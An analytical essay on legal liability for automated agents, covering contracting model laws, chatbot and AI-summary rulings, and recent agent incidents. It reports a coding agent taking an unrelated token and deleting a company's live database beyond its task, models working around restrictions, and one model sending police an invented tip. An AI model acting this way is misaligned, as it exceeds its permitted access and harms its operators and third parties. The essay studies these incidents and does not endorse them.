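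As TinyFish, a company that makes AI agents for the web, points out, the comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act assume that a program stays within its preset instructions, but also discuss future systems able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". The drafters left courts to decide how the act should apply to those systems. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It has no rule for deciding when they are, but Article 7 of the Model Law does.

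The US act's rules on errors would not help the pump manufacturer. Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 pumps instead of 10, if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, deal properly with anything she received and not have benefited from it. The section also covers some transmission errors if the parties had agreed on a procedure to detect them. But the manufacturer's own agent produced the $40 quote, and the customer received exactly what it sent. The act leaves such cases to other law, including the law of mistake.

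US mistake law could give the manufacturer a defence against the purchasing manager, because under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* it can matter that the other party had reason to know of the mistake. But the *Restatement* defines a mistake as a false belief about existing facts, which excludes wrong predictions, and the manufacturer's belief that its agent would quote about $4,000 looks rather like a prediction. Article 8 avoids this difficulty because its test is what the manufacturer could have expected.

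The drafters of the US act also received a proposal for a broader defence. TinyFish describes, but does not reproduce, a preliminary working-group memorandum arguing that an agent's operations should count as its user's acts, but that the user should have defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". TinyFish does not explain how the memorandum defined unpredictability or whether the other party's knowledge would have mattered. The act as issued has no such defence.

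Article 8 protects a customer who had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. If the defence applied regardless of what the other party knew, the manufacturer could cancel the $40 sale even if the customer honestly believed the price was a special offer. It might also try to cancel sales at $3,400, because nobody could predict which price its network would quote. Companies would then have a reason to prefer unpredictable agents, which Article 8 largely prevents.

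### Enactment so far

No state appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September ends with a model law from 2022 and has no column for this one. UNCITRAL may not have updated the table, so the missing column is weaker evidence than an empty one would be. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time it adopted the new text.

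Some countries may adopt the rules indirectly. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate model statute meant to help Commonwealth states adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

### The European Law Institute's draft terms

Companies can write similar rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, an organisation that proposes legal reforms, is preparing standard terms of this kind with UNCITRAL for deals between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May, which the institute's governing bodies have not approved. In 2025 the institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumers, which also cover the contract for supplying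 the assistant.

Under the draft terms, a company normally bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. The companies can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", and can choose among three definitions of it:

- **Contract limits:** the action falls outside the parameters or purposes written in the contract.
- **Reasonable expectations:** the parties could not reasonably have expected the action, given the type of system and its purpose.
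- **User's settings:** the action departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

The choice of definition could change the result for the pumps. Suppose the manufacturer and its customer agree that their agents may trade at prices from $3,600 to $4,400. Quotes of $40 and $3,400 are both unexpected under the contract-limits definition, but only the $40 quote is likely to be unexpected under the reasonable-expectations definition. Under the user's-settings definition, the $40 quote would not count as unexpected if someone at the manufacturer had typed $36 instead of $3,600 as the minimum, because the quote would be within the settings. The manufacturer might then have broken another of the draft terms, which requires each company to make its settings match the contract.

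Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer four versions of what happens next. In one, an unexpected outcome does not bind the user. In another, the user must object promptly, and the two companies then review the action and may agree that it should not bind. This does little to help the manufacturer if its customer wants to keep the $40 pumps. In the last two, a user that wants to reject the outcome must give prompt notice. One also lets the user accept the outcome by notice, and the other makes the outcome binding if the user does not reject it in time.

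Most of these versions protect the user more than Article 8 does, because the user can escape the contract without showing that the other company knew or should have known of the problem. An innocent customer whose agent buys at $3,400 could lose its bargain. But if both companies agreed on the price range, the customer could have checked the quote against it. Neither company would need to understand the other's agent, and a court would not have to work out what anyone expected.

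A user that can choose whether to accept an unexpected outcome may be tempted to wait and see how the market moves, as the shop owner might before ratifying her order. Requiring prompt notice limits this waiting. The version that makes silence binding goes further, because a manufacturer that waits too long has to deliver the pumps at the price its agent quoted.

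## Air Canada's chatbot and Google's AI summaries: answers their operators did not write

An automated agent can cause a loss without buying or selling anything, by giving somebody false information. The trained network's order for 340 units looked like an order from the shop, but it is less obvious that a company has said something when a program writes the answer and nobody at the company reads it before the public does.

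A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and a regional court in Munich held companies responsible for answers their automated systems gave. Courts in the US state of Georgia, in Hangzhou and in Berlin ruled for the companies. The rulings differ mostly because of who was reading the answers and what the claimant had to prove, and less because of whether anyone could have predicted the wording.

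### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. In the part of the answer reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" linked to another page of the website with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip was completed.

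Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the refund within a week. Months of emails followed. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct policy, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, thought the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The first phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though commentators sometimes quote it as the airline's own words. Air Canada's actual argument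 was broader, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for information from its human staff.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

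The duty came from the relationship between a company and its customer. Rivers thought it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, though he said almost nothing about what reasonable care would have involved.

He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, so the damages seem to be $10 too low.)

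The decision is well known but has little legal weight. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. It is not a court, according to Business Law Today, and its decisions do not bind courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada, which relied on contract terms without producing a copy of them.

The decision is even weaker as a precedent about black boxes, because Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and Rivers did not ask. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a step beyond earlier law on "pre-programmed automated tools", but the chatbot may have been such a tool. Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the employee's remark about updating it suggests a stored answer that somebody could correct. If so, the chatbot was a clear box, and a person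 had written the misleading sentence.

### Google and the two publishers

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model generates and Google displays above its ordinary search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overview then listed the features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised customers on what to do.

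A second search six days later produced a different overview with similar accusations. The first overview had also named the publisher's subsidiary, but the law firm's article that both overviews cited mentioned neither company. The model had apparently mixed them up with other companies.

The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The text eventually changed, and newer overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

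On 28 May the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. This was an interim injunction, so the publishers received no damages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the theory of liability unusual.

Google had relied on the rule that a search engine has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held this in 2018, reasoning that a search engine merely helps people find pages that others wrote and cannot check the whole internet. LG München I refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews. The overviews had their own wording and structure, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Above all, they contained accusations that were in none of the linked pages.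 The court concluded that these were Google's own statements.

Google also argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that people know they should not trust AI blindly and can check it. The judges replied that a speaker is still liable even if a listener could have found out the truth. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which the publisher is responsible for even though a careful reader could turn to the full article inside. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

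The court also worried that the publishers might otherwise have no remedy. They could not sue the law firm, because it had written nothing about them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to answer for an invented accusation that took some investigation to disprove.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google intended to appeal, and no appeal court appears to have ruled yet. Other German courts had already taken similar positions. A Hamburg court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because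 this one was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

### Whether it mattered that nobody could predict the sentence

Neither company escaped responsibility on the grounds that it could not predict its system's answer. Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether information came from "a static page or a chatbot". However, he required negligence, which depends partly on what a company could have foreseen. An airline with a well-tested chatbot could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the error was highly unusual. Air Canada offered no evidence of any testing, so Rivers never had to consider that argument. It would probably have been hard to win, because an airline has a limited number of refund policies and can check its chatbot's answers against them.

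Under the German rule that LG München I applied, someone who directly causes an infringement must stop it even if they were not at fault. Whether Google could predict the accusation was therefore irrelevant to the injunction. It could matter if the publishers sued for damages, because German law ordinarily requires intent or negligence for damages.

Unpredictability came up in the Munich case when Google argued that the injunction was unnecessary because the overviews had changed. The court answered that nobody could rule out the same algorithms producing the accusations again. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to the AI's "black box" nature, although the judges did not use that phrase. Google had also declined to sign an undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the accusations, and the court might well have granted the injunction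 for that reason alone.

The lack of a human author also weakened Google's case. Some of the accusations counted as opinions, which the German constitution protects even when they are unreasonable. The court gave this protection less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's convictions, and because they were based on false factual claims.

Google could not have known that its model would confuse these publishers with these companies, but it could expect errors of this kind. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which AI Overviews answered correctly 91% of the time, though the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. Most wrong answers harm nobody's reputation, but a company that displays summaries on this scale and knows how often they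 are wrong has good reason to expect that some will accuse innocent people.

### The case for the operators

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) sets out much of the case for companies like Google. Search engines have always used automated processes to rank and present other people's information, and it is unclear why presenting it in full sentences should make it the company's own statement. The model generates each answer in response to a particular question, from sources the company does not control. If the company were liable for every sentence, it would have a reason to restrict far more than the false ones. For example, Google might stop producing overviews for any search that combines a company's name with "scam", which would also protect real scammers.

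Warnings and visible links strengthen this case because they affect how a reasonable person understands the text. They helped OpenAI win a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters in Georgia in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT made up a summary in which Walters had been involved in embezzlement.

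The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as a statement of "actual facts", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes, and within an hour and a half he had found that the summary was false. He had also seen warnings that some of ChatGPT's information might be incorrect, the ABA Journal reports. The judge separately found no negligence or actual malice by OpenAI. In US defamation law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

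ChatGPT gave its answer to one experienced journalist, who did not believe it. In the Munich case, Google showed its overview to anyone who ran a similar search, including the publishers' potential customers, and the publishers did not need to prove fault to obtain an injunction. The two rulings therefore do not directly conflict, although the Munich judges would probably have given OpenAI's warnings less weight if a stranger had believed the story about Walters.

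In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that Google should be liable for inaccuracies in its AI summaries even though no person wrote them, because it would be liable if it had hired people to write them. They add that an exemption would give companies a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI that was both cheaper and free of liability. They mention the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. The summary damaged his reputation whether or not anyone at Google intended it to.

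The comparison with human writers is convincing on attribution but does not settle liability. A person defamed by a false story in a US newspaper normally has to show that the newspaper was at fault. If the law treated an AI summary the same way, the summary would be Google's statement, but Google could still argue that it had been careful. Schneier and Sanders also want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, but the comparison does not require this. Rivers reached the same result by treating the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, much as DeMott would treat it as a tool.

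Checking every summary before anyone reads it would be extremely expensive, but the Munich ruling may not require that. LG München I left open whether a company has to check a summary only after somebody complains, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. Grünecker suggests that this part of the ruling may affect search companies more than the finding about whose statement the summary was.

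Requiring Google to act only after a complaint would address much of the worry about excessive restriction, since Google could leave a summary up if its sources supported it. But it would protect victims less well, because the text varies from one search to the next and a business may not know what its customers have read.

### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

In a Chinese case from 2025, the unpredictability of language models did help the company. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes how Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. He tried to correct it, but the chatbot kept confirming its answer. It then produced a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if the information was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the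 Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The Hangzhou Internet Court refused to treat the promise as the company's. It reasoned that software cannot make a binding declaration of its own, and it found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to express an intention to pay. The court added that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because the output of such systems is uncertain and probabilistic.

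Liang's claim over the false information also failed. The court required fault, and found that the company had displayed clear warnings and used standard measures to improve accuracy. The court thought the company could not technically check every answer from a general-purpose chatbot, which receives unpredictable questions on every subject. He had also suffered no actual harm.

The court could have rejected the promise without relying on the nature of language models. If a human helpline employee had offered a caller $14,400 for finding a mistake, the caller would have had good reason to doubt that the company had authorised it. Air Canada's chatbot offered an ordinary refund, on plausible conditions, in answer to a question about the airline's own fares, and Moffatt spent money because of it. The airline also had the correct policy on its website, whereas the Chinese company could not prepare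 a correct answer to every question a user might ask.

The Hangzhou court's point about reliance would be troubling if other courts applied it to customer-service chatbots. A company could invite customers to ask about refunds, benefit when they believed the answers, and argue afterwards that nobody should believe a language model. Google's argument in Munich is open to the same objection.

### Imitation perfumes in Berlin

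Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court ruled for Google in a case about its AI summaries. A perfume distributor argued that Google infringed its trademarks because people who searched for cheap imitations of its brands received AI-generated lists of such products, with links to the sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim because Google was not using the brand names in its own commercial communication, as trademark law requires for infringement. In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user sees the AI text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own.

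SKW Schwarz argues that the Berlin and Munich decisions do not necessarily contradict each other. The perfume summaries largely repeated the search results, while the scam summaries went beyond them. The courts also applied different legal tests, and the Berlin case was not about false statements. Even so, the two courts had very different ideas of what an ordinary user thinks when reading an AI summary.

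The two courts also disagreed about control. LG München I emphasised that only Google could influence the algorithms. LG Berlin II found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what other people had published and on the patterns the AI recognised. Both are right, because Google decides how the system works but does not choose each sentence. The same is true of almost any company that runs a language model. A court will therefore excuse nearly all of these companies if it requires control over the particular sentence, but very few if control over the system is enough.

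Control over the system is the better test when the model invents something. The Berlin court could attribute the lists of perfumes to the websites they came from, but the accusation that the Munich publishers were running a scam did not come from any website.

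## The PocketOS deletion: a coding agent acts beyond its task

An agent that can run commands on a company's computers can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's false answer does harm only if somebody reads it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

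PocketOS deployed the agent, Cursor, which is a tool that writes and runs code. Cursor was using Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The database was on servers run by Railway, a cloud provider.

### What happened

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system meant to keep developers' mistakes from affecting customers. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk).

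To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

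The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Soon after the deletion, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS had all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS therefore did not permanently lose three months of records, but the deletion still caused disruption and manual work.

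Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab acknowledged that the API deleted volumes immediately, whereas customers using Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* treated this as an admission of some fault. Crane blamed both Railway and Cursor, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

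Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. In what he calls a confession, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. But a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation, which may not match what produced the action. The request to Railway, which Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce, is much better evidence.

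### From the instruction to the loss

A missing instruction, an unplanned condition and a learned tendency all contributed to the deletion.

| Step | Main cause | Could a fixed script have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts a staging task under general safety rules | Missing instruction: nothing specific about failed credentials | Yes, its author could forget the same case |
| The credentials do not match | Unplanned condition | Yes, but it would normally stop with an error |
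| The agent turns to deleting a volume | Learned tendency | Only if someone had written that step |
| It takes a token from an unrelated file | Learned tendency | Only if someone had told it to look there |
| Railway accepts the token and deletes the volume at once | Missing limit on the token and the API | Yes |
| The backups in the volume disappear too | Unplanned condition, though Railway's documentation described it | Yes |

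The safety rules were less complete than Crane suggests. The agent quoted most fully from a rule which prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. A human programmer would have understood that someone who objects to losing old versions of the code would also object to losing the database. Another rule, against guessing, came closer to covering the deletion, if the agent was in fact guessing.

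The middle two steps are the hardest to imagine in a clear-box program. Scripts that delete and rebuild a test database are common, and one with the wrong volume number could have destroyed the live data just as quickly. But a script would have used the credentials its author gave it, and would probably have stopped when those failed. Nobody at PocketOS wrote an instruction for the agent to search other files for a working token. A script would need that instruction, and a reader could find it in the code.

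The last two steps did not depend on the agent's reasoning. Abdelwahab says the API treated the request as it would one from an ordinary deployment script. A thief with the token, or an employee who mistyped a volume number, would have got the same result.

### Who could have prevented it

Each of the four companies controlled a different part of this sequence. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that "developer" is too imprecise for deciding who is liable, because a model maker, an application company and a business customer may all do some of the development. An investigator has to establish who created each of the conditions that led to the harm and who could reasonably have prevented it.

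PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and kept a recent backup with another provider. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Crane as a deployer in the incident. *Empty Pockets*, published on The Daily WTF, a site about bad software practice, criticises PocketOS for storing the token in its code and Railway for making tokens so powerful.

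Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. He says Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab replies that customers can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious.

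Crane may still be right about operations. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes don't seem to be limited to one kind of action, so a token for managing the live site's domains might also have been able to delete the live site's disk.

Cursor could have made its tool stop for approval before using a credential that the user had not supplied for the task. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy live systems. He also says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent, after the agent had run commands despite being told to run nothing. The admission means Cursor knew its restrictions could fail, though it doesn't prove that the same fault caused the PocketOS deletion.

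Anthropic had the most influence over the learned tendency, and it had already seen similar behaviour. On 11 February 2026, ten weeks before the deletion, it published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV, the report described risky actions taken without human permission in coding tasks. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* adds that researchers observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" when the company tried the model internally, which is fairly close to what the agent did at PocketOS. Anthropic could have trained the model further or warned toolmakers more prominently, although neither would have guaranteed that the behaviour stopped.

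Railway could probably have prevented the loss most easily. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company extended the delay to its API within days of the incident. If the API had had that delay on 24 April, Crane could have undone the deletion, whatever its cause. The waiting period in The DAO's child funds had helped in the same way.

Abdelwahab is less convincing when he says that Railway's own connection for AI tools offers only predefined actions, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", because an agent can still choose the wrong action from a short list. He also says that Railway's built-in assistant asks the user to review every destructive operation. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported that Railway's integrated agent had deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error. This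 is a single complaint on a support forum, and Railway may have changed the assistant since, but the error closely resembles the one at PocketOS.

### What contracts do with the loss

A company that could have prevented a loss may not have to pay for it, because the companies' contracts may already assign the loss to another party. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, but neither he nor Abdelwahab discusses the terms PocketOS had agreed to. Crane demands that providers publish commitments on how they will recover data, and complains that Railway had no published plan for this.

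Under standard terms for business software, the customer usually bears most of a loss like this. The vendor commonly provides the product "as is", makes customers responsible for any use of their passwords and tokens, excludes claims for lost data or profits, and caps any remaining liability at the fees paid over a recent period, often a year. With a one-year cap, a company that pays $200 a month for a coding tool could recover at most $2,400. US courts generally enforce these limits between businesses, although many states make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

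A clause about tokens would be especially useful to Railway, which received a valid token from its customer and carried out the request. Under UNCITRAL's approach to attribution, the request would be PocketOS's own, even if PocketOS did not expect it. PocketOS could answer that a careful provider would have checked before wiping a disk in active use, but that argument concerns Railway's duties, not whose request it was.

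The rental businesses were in a weaker position. Their contracts were with PocketOS, which may have capped its own liability. They could try to sue Cursor, Anthropic or Railway for negligence, but US law often prevents people from recovering purely financial losses from a defendant they have no contract with. PocketOS could face the same difficulty with Anthropic if it obtained the model through Cursor. So the rental businesses may well bear the loss, even though they had the least influence over the agent.

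Contract terms do not prevent a regulator from acting against misleading advertising. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he would resist treating AI tools as independent actors. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed holding an AI writing service liable merely because customers could use it to deceive people. On the same day, he supported a case against another company for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By that standard, Cursor could face more risk from its claims about its guardrails than from its agent's ability to delete a database. However, nobody has established that those claims were deceptive, and Ferguson's remarks are not law.

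Liability is also unclear where there is no contract. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts are unsure whether the model's maker or the business using it should answer for an agent's actions. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would put more of the liability on developers.

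### The false tip to Philadelphia police

By contrast, Anthropic was both developer and deployer in a test it ran in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed on 9 October that the company's models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. The company said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

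In one of them, Anthropic had asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

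One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote in the form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description and the model had not seen anyone.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department learned of the tip, dated 18 July, only when Anthropic contacted it on 7 October, and called the nearly twelve-week delay unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

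This model stayed closer to its task than the agent at PocketOS did. It had to perform an example task on a page with a tip form, and the obvious choice was to send a tip. The main cause of the false tip was a missing instruction, and a simple script that filled in every form it found could also have sent the police a false message. The model's training explains the content of the tip, since a script would have sent filler text or a stock phrase, while the model wrote something that a detective might have followed up.

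Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of trouble without understanding the model at all. Random webpages include some run by police forces, hospitals and courts, so anyone who lets a program act on random webpages should expect it to reach one of these eventually. Banning the program from submitting forms would have prevented the problem, as would testing it on copies of webpages with no connection to the real sites.

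Anthropic included the tip in the same report as cases that look more like PocketOS. Fortune reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. At PocketOS, the agent got around mismatched credentials by using a token from another file. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which suggests that it sees the behaviour as at least partly learned, not just the result of careless instructions.

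### Too much access, or an act nobody could expect

One reading of the PocketOS deletion, roughly Brinsa's, is that the deployer gave the agent too much access, so the opacity of the model explains little. He says the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given, and that access usually determines how much damage is possible. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user told another, sungkhum, much the same. The user thought customers would be fine if they didn't leave a live key "in a random file like this guy did".

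This account explains the size of the loss well. Anyone who knew what the token could do and that the backups were in the same volume could have worked out the worst case without knowing anything about language models. The account explains less well why the loss happened that Friday. The token was already in a file, and an ordinary script working on staging would have left it there. PocketOS needed to protect the file from its own software only because that software might look for a way around an obstacle.

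Crane argues that no reasonable deployer would have expected this. PocketOS was using what he considered the best model available, in a popular tool, with explicit safety rules, a setup he says the vendors recommend. The particular sequence was hard to predict, because Crane would have had to expect a credential error, a search through unrelated files, a token with powers he didn't know about, and a deletion that reached the live system.

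Whether the deletion was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Few deployers would have expected an agent on a test task to find a domain token and delete the live database, but by April 2026 most software companies should have expected an agent that can run commands to damage something within its reach. The broader description seems more appropriate for deciding whether PocketOS should have kept better backups, because a good backup protects against every version of the accident. Crane himself wrote that the failures at Cursor and Railway had made the deletion "inevitable", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

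But PocketOS's ignorance was more excusable than its suppliers'. A small company that makes rental software may not read a model developer's risk report, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process steered customers towards overly powerful tokens. Anthropic had recorded the tendency to acquire tokens, and Cursor knew that its agent sometimes ignored restrictions. Neither could predict this deletion, but both were better placed than Crane to expect one like it. If a court excused all of them because the model is a black box, it would overlook what Anthropic and Cursor had learned from watching it. Researchers have begun to measure how well people can predict an agent's actions from such observations.

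With each published accident, a company that gives a coding agent access to its only copy of its customers' records will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to delete them. Alexander Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (July 2026; Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped out a developer's work.

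## Experiments on predicting and explaining what an agent will do

Before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic had learned something about its model's habits by watching it work. A deployer can do the same on a smaller scale by testing an agent before relying on it, or can read the agent's explanations. Researchers have studied both methods. Many of the tests use shopping agents, because an experimenter can change one detail of a product page and count what the agents buy.

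### What changes an agent's purchases

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop. In each trial, an agent picked one of eight products of the same kind, such as mousepads or toothpaste, displayed in two rows. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" to random products. They ran between 3,700 and 4,000 trials with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

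All three models preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, as most people would, but a product's position also affected their choices. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose the same product in the middle of the top row.

To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a standard statistical model in which each feature adds a fixed amount, β, to a product's appeal. If the agent would otherwise choose a product with probability π, the feature changes that probability to

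π′ = πe^β / (1 − π + πe^β)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the "Overall Pick" tag had a β of 1.897, so e^β is about 6.67. The tag therefore raises a product's chance of selection from 10% to 0.667 / 1.567, or about 42.6%. It raises the same 10% chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.9% with GPT-4.1, while a "Sponsored" tag lowers it to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. The tags were assigned at random and carried no information about quality, but nothing in the agents' input showed this.

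With these figures, a deployer can expect the agent to favour whatever the shop recommends, and can estimate by how much, even though nobody can read the model. The deployer still can't predict which mousepad the agent will buy on a particular day. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents' choices shift "predictably and substantially" when researchers change what is on the page. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) tested leading models with default options, suggestions and highlighted information, using human behaviour as the baseline.

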